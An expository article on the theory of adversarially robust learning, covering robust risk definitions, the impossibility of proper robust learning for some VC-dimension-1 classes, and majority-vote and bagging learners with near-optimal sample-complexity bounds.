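# Learning and certifying classifiers when test inputs are chosen by an adversary

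## Learning from examples when test inputs may be altered

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to a message, or "healthy" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. A learning algorithm builds a classifier from labelled examples, and the standard theory of machine learning explains how many examples it needs, assuming that later inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Adversarially robust learning still assumes that the training examples are uncorrupted, but an adversary may alter each test input before the classifier receives it. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a small change to the image. Such test-time alterations are called evasion attacks. Poisoning attacks, in which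 the adversary corrupts the training data, are a separate subject.

A one-dimensional example can illustrate most of the definitions. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 10, unaltered inputs are spread evenly over that range, and the correct label is 1 for inputs of at least 5 and 0 for the rest. The learner knows that the rule is a threshold but not its value. The adversary may move any test input by up to 0.5 in either direction.

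### Learning without the adversary

Without an adversary, the learner receives n independently drawn, labelled examples and sets its threshold at the smallest example with label 1. That threshold is at or above 5, and the classifier errs only on numbers between 5 and the threshold. For its error rate to exceed ε, no training example can have fallen in the stretch just above 5 that holds a fraction ε of all inputs. One draw misses that stretch with probability 1 − ε, so all n miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With 300 examples, the chance of an error rate above 1% is therefore below 5%.

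This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, a kind that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The user tolerates an error of up to ε, and a chance of up to δ that an unlucky sample leads to a larger error. A class H of classifiers is PAC learnable if some algorithm can meet every choice of ε and δ with a finite sample whose size does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The calculation above did not depend on the numbers being evenly spread. The learner in the example uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means picking a member of H with the fewest training errors.

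Richer classes need more examples, and the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold gives label 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Intervals, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, have d = 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points they cannot give 1 to the outer two and 0 to the middle one. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3.

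The VC dimension limits how many distinct labellings a class can produce on a sample. Ten points have 1,024 possible labellings, of which thresholds produce 11 and intervals 56. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n points when n is at least d, where e is Euler's number. This bound grows polynomially in n, so a moderate sample is enough to rule out nearly every bad candidate.

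The required sample size depends on whether the class contains a perfect classifier. In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero error, and learning requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best member of H. This requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, because distinguishing a 30% error rate from a 31% one requires estimating a proportion to within a percentage point, and the uncertainty in a proportion shrinks only like 1/√n. ERM achieves the realizable rate up to a factor of log(1/ε). As Gourdeau recounts, Steve Hanneke removed that factor in 2016 with a different algorithm.

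### Adding the adversary

A perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. In the example, U(x) is the interval from x − 0.5 to x + 0.5. For images, a common choice lets every pixel value change by at most a small amount. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, requires only that U(x) is never empty, so U need not be based on a distance.

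The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that a random labelled example (x, y) leaves the adversary a winning move:

R_U(h) = P[ there is some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ].

Suppose the learner chooses the threshold 6. Its ordinary error is 10%, because it misclassifies the numbers between 5 and 6. Its robust risk is 15%, because the adversary can also push any number between 6 and 6.5 below the threshold.

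Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, split this loss into two parts. The error region contains the examples that h already mislabels without any help from the adversary. The margin area contains the inputs x whose set U(x) includes a point that h labels differently from x. On the line, for the threshold 6, they look like this:

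| Honest input x | True label | Label from h | In error region | In margin area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 5 to 5.5 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 5.5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 6 to 6.5 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 6.5 and above | 1 | 1 | no | no |

The error region and the margin area each have probability 10% and overlap on 5%, so the robust risk, which is the probability of their union, is 15%. (This requires that x itself belongs to U(x), as Ashtiani and colleagues assume.) *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) defines robust loss by the same union, as the share of examples where the classifier is either inaccurate or not robust. The split is useful because only the error region requires true labels to measure. The margin area depends only on h and U, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate its probability, provided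 one can decide whether a given x belongs to it.

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), the natural counterpart of ERM, picks a member of H with the fewest robust training errors. If the largest training example with label 0 is 4.2 and the smallest with label 1 is 5.8, ERM may return any threshold above 4.2 and up to 5.8. RERM must allow for the adversary moving either example by up to 0.5, so it returns a threshold above 4.7 and up to 5.3. If the two examples were less than 1 apart, every threshold would make at least one robust training error.

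Nobody can carry out RERM exactly for neural networks. Adversarial training approximates it. An attack algorithm searches U(x) for an altered input on which the current model does badly, and the training step adjusts the model's parameters to fit that input. The search may miss the worst alteration, and the adjustment may not reach the best parameters. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats adversarial training methods as heuristics for RERM, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes RERM as the formalization of adversarial training.

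The realizable and agnostic settings carry over, but realizability becomes a stricter condition. A distribution is robustly realizable if some member of H has zero robust risk, not just zero error. The evenly spread numbers are realizable, since the threshold 5 makes no mistakes on honest inputs, but they are not robustly realizable, since the adversary can move some honest inputs across any threshold between 0 and 10. They become robustly realizable if honest inputs never fall between 4.5 and 5.5.

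### Votes among classifiers and the dual dimension

ERM and RERM are proper learners because their output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among members of H. If H is the class of intervals, the majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 2, from 1 to 5 and from 4 to 6 is not in H, because at least two of them contain a point exactly when it lies between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5. In ordinary learning, requiring the learner to be proper increases the required sample size only a little, although Gourdeau points out that it can make the computation much harder. In robust learning, however, for some classes with d = 1 every proper learner fails.

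Votes bring in another measure of richness. Write the labels of a class as a table, with a row for each classifier and a column for each input. A set of columns counts towards the VC dimension if the rows show every possible pattern on it. For the dual VC dimension d*, inputs and classifiers swap roles: a set of rows counts if the columns show every possible pattern on it. Here is a class of three classifiers on eight inputs:

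| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns contain all eight patterns on the three rows, so d* = 3. But d = 1, because labelling two inputs in all four ways would take four classifiers, and there are only three. The same construction with more rows gives d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, the largest value possible for a class of VC dimension d. For many familiar classes, d* is far below this maximum. Montasser notes that the two dimensions are equal for halfspaces (classifiers that divide space with a flat boundary) and polynomially related for feed-forward networks with threshold activations.

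The dual dimension, d*, matters when a learner replaces a vote among a huge number of classifiers with a vote among a few of them, chosen at random. The same small vote has to closely match the large one on every input, because the adversary will look for any input where it doesn't. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, for a fixed accuracy, on the order of d* voters are enough, plus a term for the chance of an unlucky choice.

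### Which label an altered input should have

Robust risk, as defined above, compares the classifier's prediction at every point in U(x) with the label of the original input x. But an altered input may have a different true label. If the adversary moves 4.8 to 5.2, for example, the true label changes from 0 to 1. A second definition compares the prediction at the altered input z with the true label of z. If c is the true labelling function, an attack succeeds under the first definition when h(z) ≠ c(x), and under the second when h(z) ≠ c(z). Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call these risks "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball" respectively.

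Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the same two notions "corrupted instance" and "error region". Their error-region risk is the exact-in-the-ball risk, not the probability of the error region in the table above. They also list a third notion from the literature, the margin area by itself, which counts any change of prediction, h(z) ≠ h(x), as a success for the adversary.

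On the line, the correct threshold, 5, has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, as does any perfect classifier. Its constant-in-the-ball risk is 10%, because the adversary can move every input between 4.5 and 5.5 across the threshold. Every other threshold from 4.5 to 5.5 has the same constant-in-the-ball risk, so minimizing that risk need not recover the true rule. Exact-in-the-ball risk can also be the larger of the two, as it is for the threshold 6, where it is 20% and constant-in-the-ball risk is 15%. When the adversary moves 4.8 to 5.2, for example, the classifier still answers 0, which matches the original label but is wrong for the new point.

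The gap can be much wider. Suppose the inputs are random bit strings, the true rule outputs 1 when three particular bits are all 1, and the adversary can flip one bit. By Gourdeau's formula, the true rule has constant-in-the-ball risk 1/2, while the classifier that always outputs 0 has risk 1/8. For a parity rule, which outputs whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, flipping any one of those bits changes the answer, so the true rule has risk 1.

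This looks like a strong case for the exact-in-the-ball definition, which both Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues prefer. Its drawback is that the learner never sees true labels away from the training points. Suppose that the first two bits of every honest input agree, and that the true rule copies either the first bit or the second. No sample can reveal which bit it copies. When the adversary flips one of the two bits, the two candidate rules disagree, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. The classifier's risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1, so one of these risks is at least 1/2. Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to show that, against an adversary who can flip a single bit, a class is efficiently learnable for all distributions only if it consists of at most two functions that disagree everywhere.

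The constant-in-the-ball definition avoids this impossibility partly by lowering the standard. In the two-bit example, flipping the bit that a rule copies changes its answer, so each candidate rule has robust risk 1. The learner only has to match the best of these rules, which any classifier does. In return, the learner can compute the loss on its training data from the label y, the classifier and U. The definitions coincide when alterations never change the true label. Gourdeau contrasts photographs of boats and dogs, where small changes will not turn one into the other, with handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. The positive results on sample size use the constant-in-the-ball definition, which is what "robust risk" means from here on unless stated otherwise.

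### Premises of the theorems

Those results all assume that the learner knows U and that its training examples are unaltered, independent draws from the distribution that also generates the test examples before the adversary alters them. The guarantees are worst-case, so a stated sample size must suffice for every distribution that the setting allows and, in the most general theorems, for every perturbation map.

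The adversary knows the finished classifier and has unlimited computing power. An example counts as an error whenever U(x) contains a harmful z, even if, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, finding it would be computationally infeasible. Every test input must come from the set U(x) of some honest x. Robust risk therefore does not cover inputs that the adversary invents from scratch, and guarantees for those inputs rely on classifiers that may decline to answer.

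## A simple class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Classes of VC dimension 1, such as thresholds, are among the easiest to learn without an adversary. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that there is a class with d = 1 and a perturbation map for which neither RERM nor any other proper learner learns robustly, even in the robustly realizable case. For every proper learner and every sample size, there is a distribution on which some member of the class has zero robust risk, yet the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

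### Private perturbation points

The proof starts with a handful of inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, …, called centres, which are far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. Every centre has true label 1. A classifier loses at a centre if it gives label 0 to any point in that centre's perturbation set, because the adversary can then substitute that point for the centre.

To get a class with a tiny VC dimension whose members lose at the centres in every possible pattern, Montasser and colleagues build one classifier per pattern. For the pattern "lose at x₁ and x₃ only", they pick one point from U(x₁) and one from U(x₃), neither of them a centre. The classifier labels these two points 0 and everything else 1. Each classifier has its own private points, which no other classifier labels 0. Three centres have eight patterns, which need twelve private points, four in each perturbation set.

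This class has d = 1, however many centres there are. To label two inputs in all four ways, a class must contain two classifiers that give the first input label 0, one for each label of the second input, but in this class no input gets label 0 from more than one classifier.

All the classifiers label every centre correctly, so their ordinary errors are identical. They differ only in the centres at which the adversary can make them err.

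### Six centres and fifteen classifiers

If the class contains a classifier for every pattern, the learner can always choose the one with no private points, which labels everything 1 and never loses. To defeat a learner that sees m examples, Montasser and colleagues therefore take 3m centres and keep only the classifiers that lose at exactly m of them. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the centres, so the only classifier in the class with zero robust risk is the one that loses at the other m.

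The learner may be given the centres, the class, the perturbation map and the fact that every label is 1. It lacks only the list of centres that can occur.

For m = 2, there are six centres. Fifteen pairs can be chosen from six, so there are fifteen classifiers and fifteen possible distributions, each uniform over four centres. Suppose that one of these distributions is picked at random and that the learner's two examples are x₁ and x₂. The distribution must also contain two of the other four centres, and all six possibilities are equally likely. Say the learner returns the classifier that loses at x₃ and x₄:

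| Remaining centres in the distribution | Probability | Robust risk of the output |
|---|---|---|
| x₅ and x₆ | 1/6 | 0 |
| one of x₃, x₄ and one of x₅, x₆ | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The expected robust risk is 4/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4. By symmetry, any other pair of unseen centres gives the same result. A classifier that loses at a seen centre is a worse choice, because that centre certainly belongs to the distribution, while an unseen one belongs to it with probability 1/2. If both examples are the same centre, the learner has less information, and its expected risk is at least 3/10.

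The calculation is the same for larger m. After m examples, each unseen centre has at least a 1/2 chance of belonging to the distribution. The output loses at m centres, so on average at least m/2 of them are among the 2m that can occur, and the expected robust risk is at least 1/4. The published proof treats the output as if it lost only at unseen centres, but the theorem still holds without that assumption because losing at a seen centre only raises the risk. Randomizing the choice of classifier doesn't help, because the bound holds for each choice the learner might make.

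The learner's expected risk, averaged over the distributions, is at least 1/4, so some distribution gives it an expected risk of at least 1/4. If the risk on that distribution exceeds 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

### One class for every sample size

The six-centre class on its own is learnable. After 20 examples, the learner has seen all four centres of the distribution with probability nearly 99%, and RERM then returns the perfect classifier. To build a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such classes, with a separate group of 3m centres for each m. Each classifier gives label 0 to every centre outside its own group, so choosing a classifier from another group doesn't help the learner.

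The combined class still has d = 1. Each private point gets label 0 from only one classifier, so no pair of inputs that includes a private point can take all four labellings. No pair of centres can either, because two centres from the same group always get the same label and two from different groups never both get label 1.

So for any sample size fixed in advance, some group is too large for the learner, which rules out a PAC guarantee. RERM still finds the perfect classifier for a given distribution of this kind once the sample includes all 2m centres that can occur.

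### Where the classical argument breaks

The usual justification for ERM is uniform convergence. With a large enough sample, the training errors of all classifiers in the class are simultaneously close to their true errors, so the classifier with the fewest training errors must be nearly the best. The same argument would justify RERM if robust training risk were close to true robust risk throughout the class. In the construction it isn't, because a classifier that loses at m unseen centres has a robust training risk of zero, while its true robust risk can be as high as 1/2.

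Uniform convergence of robust risk depends on the robust loss class. For each classifier in H, this class contains the function that equals 1 on a labelled example if the adversary can make the classifier err on it, and 0 otherwise. Montasser's 2023 thesis explains that a sample on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for uniform convergence, where D is the VC dimension of the robust loss class. Without an adversary, D equals d, the VC dimension of H. In the combined class above, d is 1 and D is infinite.

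Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, had already found that D can exceed d by any amount. Their inputs are the points of a grid with whole-number coordinates. Each classifier gives label 1 to a single grid point, and the adversary may change every coordinate by up to 1. No classifier gives label 1 to two points, so d = 1. In two dimensions, take the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with true label 0:

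| Grid point with label 1 | Adversary wins at (−1, 1) | Adversary wins at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

The losses take all four possible patterns on two inputs. In a grid with d dimensions, the same construction gives every pattern on d inputs. Montasser credits this construction as the first of its kind and describes the 2019 one as independent.

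A large D alone does not make every proper learner fail. On the grid, a proper learner can restrict itself to 100 classifiers whose special points are far apart. In the robustly realizable setting, all labels on the grid must be 0, and a classifier's robust risk is the probability that an honest input falls next to its special point. The neighbourhoods of the 100 special points do not overlap, so at least one of the classifiers has a robust risk of 1% or less, and the sample size needed to find a good one does not grow with the number of dimensions. The 2019 construction rules out this strategy by making every classifier incur robust loss at a third of the centres in its group.

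The adversary's freedom to choose after seeing the classifier is essential to the gap. Suppose the adversary had to commit in advance to a rule φ that replaces each input x with a single point φ(x) in U(x). The losses would then be ordinary errors at the points φ(x), and their VC dimension would be at most d, a fact used in Montasser's 2026 paper on bagging. If the adversary instead has at most k options per input, a sample of n examples expands to at most nk inputs, which a class of VC dimension d can label in at most (enk/d)^d ways by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. That number falls below 2^n once n is much larger than d log k, so D is at most on the order of d log k.

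Each centre in a group of 3m needs a private point for every classifier that loses there. This takes 5 points when m = 2 and about 10 million when m = 10, so log k grows in proportion to m. Montasser and colleagues conclude that the number of examples a proper learner needs sometimes grows at least like log k, even when d = 1, while an improper learner can manage with a number that does not depend on k.

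### How artificial the construction is

Montasser and colleagues use an ordinary perturbation map, in which U(x) is the ball of some fixed radius around x in a metric space. Any ball in Euclidean space contains infinitely many points, which leaves room for all the private ones. Requiring alterations to be small under a sensible distance therefore does not avoid the theorem.

The classifiers are much stranger than the map, since each answers 1 throughout the neighbourhood of a centre except at one isolated point. In the original construction, a slightly different radius could also change the outcome, because a private point might lie just inside the ball. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) removes this dependence with a construction on the number line that swaps the two labels and gives each classifier its own prime number. For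 a ball of radius r, the classifier with the prime 2 has private points at distances r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on from the centres where it loses, and the classifier with the prime 3 has them at r/3, r/9, r/27 and so on. Powers of different primes never coincide, so the points stay private and d is still 1. But they come arbitrarily close to the centre, so the classifier loses there against an adversary with any radius above zero. Proper learning therefore fails even if the best classifier in the class is perfect against a larger ball than the learner has to withstand.

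A user could also fairly object that the centres all have label 1, so anyone would simply answer 1. The example is hard only because the output must belong to a class whose members all have holes. Adding the constant classifier to the class makes these particular distributions easy, but for the original class this is improper learning.

The theorem does not imply that proper learning fails for any particular class used in practice. Cullina and colleagues proved that for halfspaces, D equals d against any adversary limited to a bounded ball in a standard norm, so uniform convergence holds and RERM works. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the gap between proper and improper learning occurs for neural networks, including those with bounded weights.

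*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial answer by bounding the gap between training and true robust risk for all fully connected networks of a given depth and width whose weight matrices have bounded norms. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, so uniform convergence holds for these networks. However, it applies to a loss that varies gradually with the network's numerical output, not to the number of errors. It is also proportional to the product of the norm limits of all the layers. For ten layers with a limit of 10 each, the product is 10^10, and n would have to reach 10^20 before √n equaled it. At realistic sample sizes, such a bound does not guarantee that adversarial training will work on new inputs.

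In practice, robust performance on training data is often a poor guide to robust performance on new inputs. Xiao and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on nearly 100% of its training images but only 47% of its test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Later methods reached about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust training loss but worsens robust performance on new data. Montasser and colleagues took such gaps as a hint that RERM might not be enough. The theorem shows that these gaps can occur even when the VC dimension is low, but it does not identify their cause in real networks, where a shortage of data could also produce them.

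### Why a majority vote escapes

In the six-centre class, the majority vote of any three different classifiers has zero robust risk on all fifteen distributions. At most one of the three gives label 0 to any private point, so the majority vote gives label 1 to every input. Each classifier still misclassifies a private point at two centres, but if two of them do so at the same centre, the points are different and the adversary can submit only one. No proper learner can output this majority vote, because every classifier in the class misclassifies some point and the vote misclassifies none.

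The adversary's chance of winning depends on whether it moves before or after the classifier is drawn. Suppose one of the fifteen classifiers is drawn at random and the test input is x₁. If the adversary sees the draw first, it wins with probability 5/15, or 1/3, since five classifiers lose at x₁. If it must choose the altered input before the draw, it wins with probability at most 1/15. A vote among all fifteen puts the adversary in this second, weaker position, because it must find one point that fools at least half of them. With nine centres and m = 3, the first probability is still 1/3 and the second is at most 1/84.

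Montasser's 2026 paper extends this comparison to every class of finite VC dimension d, in the robustly realizable setting. Suppose RERM is trained on many independent samples of size n, and for a random test example the adversary chooses the single altered input that fools the largest share of the resulting classifiers. On average that share is on the order of d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. If the adversary instead sees the one RERM classifier it is attacking before choosing the input, its chance of success need not shrink at all as n grows.

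This is because the best single input against the whole population of classifiers does not depend on any particular sample. It works like the rule φ that the adversary fixes in advance, which ordinary learning theory covers. A real learner has only one sample, so the bagging learners of 2026 imitate the vote by retraining on random parts of that sample.

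## How many examples robust learning needs

For every class with finite VC dimension d and every perturbation map U, some improper learner learns robustly. Montasser and colleagues proved this in the same 2019 paper that ruled out proper learners, but their learner could need a number of examples exponential in d. In August 2026 Montasser proved that this exponential dependence is unnecessary in the robustly realizable setting, where on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. In September Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof and a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for the agnostic setting. Both papers disclose help from AI models. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main ideas emerged from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

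These sample sizes match those of ordinary learning up to constant factors. No learner can improve on them for every U, because when U(x) = {x} the adversary can only choose x, and robust learning is the same as ordinary learning.

### The 2019 learner

The 2019 proof uses sample compression. Suppose k of the n training examples are enough to reconstruct the classifier a learner outputs, and this classifier makes no robust error on the sample. There are at most n^k ordered choices of the k examples, and for each choice the other n − k examples are independent of the reconstructed classifier. If that classifier has robust risk above ε, it makes no robust error on those n − k examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). Summing over all the choices shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of the learner's output is at most on the order of (k log n + log(1/δ))/n.

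The learner therefore needs a vote that is robustly correct on the whole sample but depends on few examples. Montasser and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the sample whose size is a certain multiple of d. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. Replace each training example by all the points in its perturbation set. There may be infinitely many, but points that every classifier in the pool labels alike are interchangeable, so one of each kind is enough. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, with inputs and classifiers swapped, limits the number of kinds.
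3. Apply boosting, which picks voters one at a time and gives more weight to the points that earlier voters got wrong. For any weighting, the pool contains a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every point.
4. Keep a random selection of voters, on the order of d* of them. This changes the share of correct voters at any point by less than 1/18, and 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, so the majority is still right everywhere.

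Each voter depends on about d examples and there are about d* voters, so k is on the order of d·d*. The sample size is then about d·d*/ε times a logarithmic factor. Since d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, the sample size can be exponential in d. For halfspaces, where d* = d, it is only quadratic.

### Voting over random halves of the sample

The 2026 learners are simpler. Both use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Montasser runs RERM on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the training set with replacement. Hanneke and Shaeiri use binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2. Its idealized form runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the n training examples and labels a point 1 if at least half of the resulting classifiers do.

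Training 2^n classifiers is impractical, but classifiers trained on a random selection of subsets can approximate the full vote. The number of subsets needed grows with the dual dimension d*, so d* now affects the amount of computation instead of the amount of data.

The six-centre class from the previous section shows what the vote achieves. It has one classifier for each pair of centres, which errs at one private point near each centre of its pair. Suppose the distribution is uniform over x₁ to x₄ and the sample contains each of them once. RERM may return any classifier that does not lose at a centre in its training set. In a bad case, it returns the classifier that loses at x₅ and at the highest-numbered of x₁ to x₄ that is missing from its training set. It returns the classifier that loses at x₅ and x₆, and so never loses on this distribution, only when all four are present.

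Now leave out one example at a time, train on the other three, and test on the one left out:

| Example left out | RERM on the other three | Share of subset classifiers that one altered input fools | Vote over all eight subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₄ | wrong | 1 | wrong |
| x₃ | wrong | 1/2 | right (ties go to label 1) |
| x₂ | wrong | 1/4 | right |
| x₁ | wrong | 1/8 | right |

A single RERM fails on all four examples, while the vote fails on one. For instance, when x₃ is left out, half of the subsets also lack x₄. On those subsets, RERM returns the classifier that fails on x₄ but not on x₃.

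### Why the vote makes at most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a similar result for every class and every perturbation map. It applies to any sample of n examples on which some member of H makes no robust error. If we leave out each example in turn, run binomial bagging on the rest, and test the vote on the example left out, the vote makes a robust error on at most 60d of the n examples, however large n is.

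For each of these q examples, we fix one witness, which is a point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote mislabels. In the rest of the proof, we count subsets of the sample in two ways.

**Many subsets err on many witnesses.** Exactly half of the 2^n subsets omit example i, and their classifiers are the voters in the vote that failed at zᵢ. At least half of those voters are wrong at zᵢ, which is a quarter of all subsets. This is true of every witness, so the average subset's classifier errs on at least q/4 of them. Let g be the share of subsets whose classifiers err on at least q/5 witnesses. The average is then at most

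g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

and for this to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

**There are few patterns of errors.** A classifier's error pattern is the list of witnesses on which it errs. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most M = (eq/d)^d such patterns when q is at least d. (If q is smaller than d, the claim already holds.) At least 2^n/16 subsets have classifiers that err on at least q/5 witnesses. These classifiers have at most M patterns among them, so at least 2^n/(16M) of the subsets share a single pattern with at least q/5 errors.

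**Few subsets share a pattern with many errors.** If a subset contains example i, its RERM labels every point of U(xᵢ) correctly, including zᵢ, so an RERM can err at zᵢ only if its subset omits example i. If a pattern has at least q/5 errors, all the subsets that share it must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(n − q/5) such subsets.

Putting the two counts together gives 2^n/(16M) ≤ 2^(n − q/5), or

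2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The gap widens for larger q because the left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q must be below 60d. If d = 0, the class has only one classifier and the vote makes no mistakes.

The result can also be understood in terms of how much a classifier's errors reveal about its training set. Each error at a witness reveals that a particular example was missing, which is one bit of information because each example is missing with probability 1/2. Frequent errors on many witnesses would reveal many bits, but a class of VC dimension d has too few error patterns to convey that much information. Hanneke and Shaeiri sketch a version of the proof along these lines.

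The argument does not depend on the size of U(x), because the adversary needs only one point that fools half of the voters, and one such point per example is enough.

### The bound in numbers

When n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the test example. The leave-one-out count therefore implies that a vote trained on n − 1 examples has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/n. For d = 10, this bound is 0.01 at about 60,000 examples.

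The 2019 bound has an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor, so only its growth is comparable. This table leaves both out and takes the largest possible d* for each d, with ε = 0.01:

| d | Largest possible d* | d·d*/ε (2019) | 60d/ε (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 31,500 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2,047,000 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | about 4.2 billion | 120,000 |

The constant 60 is larger than necessary. For d = 10, the inequality above already fails at q = 350, which reduces the number of examples from 60,000 to 35,000.

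### From expected risk to high probability

A learner with low expected risk can still occasionally produce a classifier with high risk. A user who wants robust risk below 1% with 95% confidence could apply Markov's inequality and require an expected risk of 0.05%, but for d = 10 this takes 1.2 million examples. In general, this approach multiplies the sample size by 1/δ, while the optimal bound only adds a term of order log(1/δ)/ε.

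To get there, Hanneke and Shaeiri adapt a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues developed for ordinary learning in 2023. Train a separate vote on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and imagine testing each vote on the next example, number t + 1. The total number of mistakes in these tests connects two quantities:

- Given the first t examples, the chance of a mistake on the next one is exactly the robust risk of that vote.
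- Given the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last. The chance of a mistake is then the leave-one-out rate, which is at most 60d/(t + 1). Over the whole range of t this adds up to at most 60d × ln 4, or about 83d.

Standard concentration inequalities show that the actual number of mistakes is close to both sums, up to a term of order log(1/δ), so the average robust risk of the votes is on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/n. The final classifier takes the majority of all these votes. If it errs at some altered input, at least half of the votes err at the same input, so its robust risk is at most twice their average.

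Montasser uses the same averaging step but reaches the leave-one-out bound differently. The proof starts from the quantity described at the end of the previous section, the largest share of independently trained RERMs that a single altered input can fool. To avoid the logarithmic factor in the average of this share, Montasser uses the average of its square, which recent results on ordinary learning bound on the order of d/n. This is enough because a vote fails only where the share is at least 1/2, and the square of such a share is at least half the share itself.

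To make the argument work with one sample instead of many, Montasser treats the sample itself as the distribution and draws bootstrap samples independently from it. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws misses any given example with probability at least 1/e. If the vote fails on an example when that example is left out, some altered version of it fools at least half of the classifiers trained without it, and so at least 1/(2e) of all classifiers trained on bootstraps of the full sample. The bound on the square implies that few examples can have this property.

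### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may make robust errors even on its training examples, so the counting argument no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace it with a comparison between the examples that a random subset keeps and those it omits. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample does. It can make more errors at the witnesses of the omitted examples, but only on the order of √(dn) more, because a class of VC dimension d can fit a random division of n points into kept and omitted only to a limited extent. Each example, when left out of training, has an altered version that fools the largest share of voters. Averaged over the sample, this share exceeds the best robust error rate in the class by at most the order of √(d/n).

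A simple majority vote would not preserve this guarantee. Suppose the best classifier has a robust risk of 10% and the average share of voters fooled is 10%. The adversary might be able to fool exactly half of the voters on 20% of the examples and none on the rest. The majority vote could then be wrong on 20% of examples, twice the best classifier's risk, and more data would not help.

The solution is to learn a threshold, the share of voters that must choose label 1 for the classifier to output 1. If an example has true label 0 and the adversary can fool at most 30% of the voters with any single altered input, the classifier errs on that example when the threshold is 30% or lower. A threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would therefore cause an error with probability 0.3, the same as the fooled share. Examples with label 1 work the same way. The robust risk averaged over all thresholds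 thus equals the average fooled share, here 10%, so at least one threshold has a robust risk of 10% or less. The learner picks a threshold using the held-out last third of the sample. This adds little to the sample size because thresholds have a VC dimension of 1.

The full theorem also adapts to the best robust risk R* in the class. Up to constants, the required sample size is

(d + log(1/δ)) × (R*/ε² + 1/ε).

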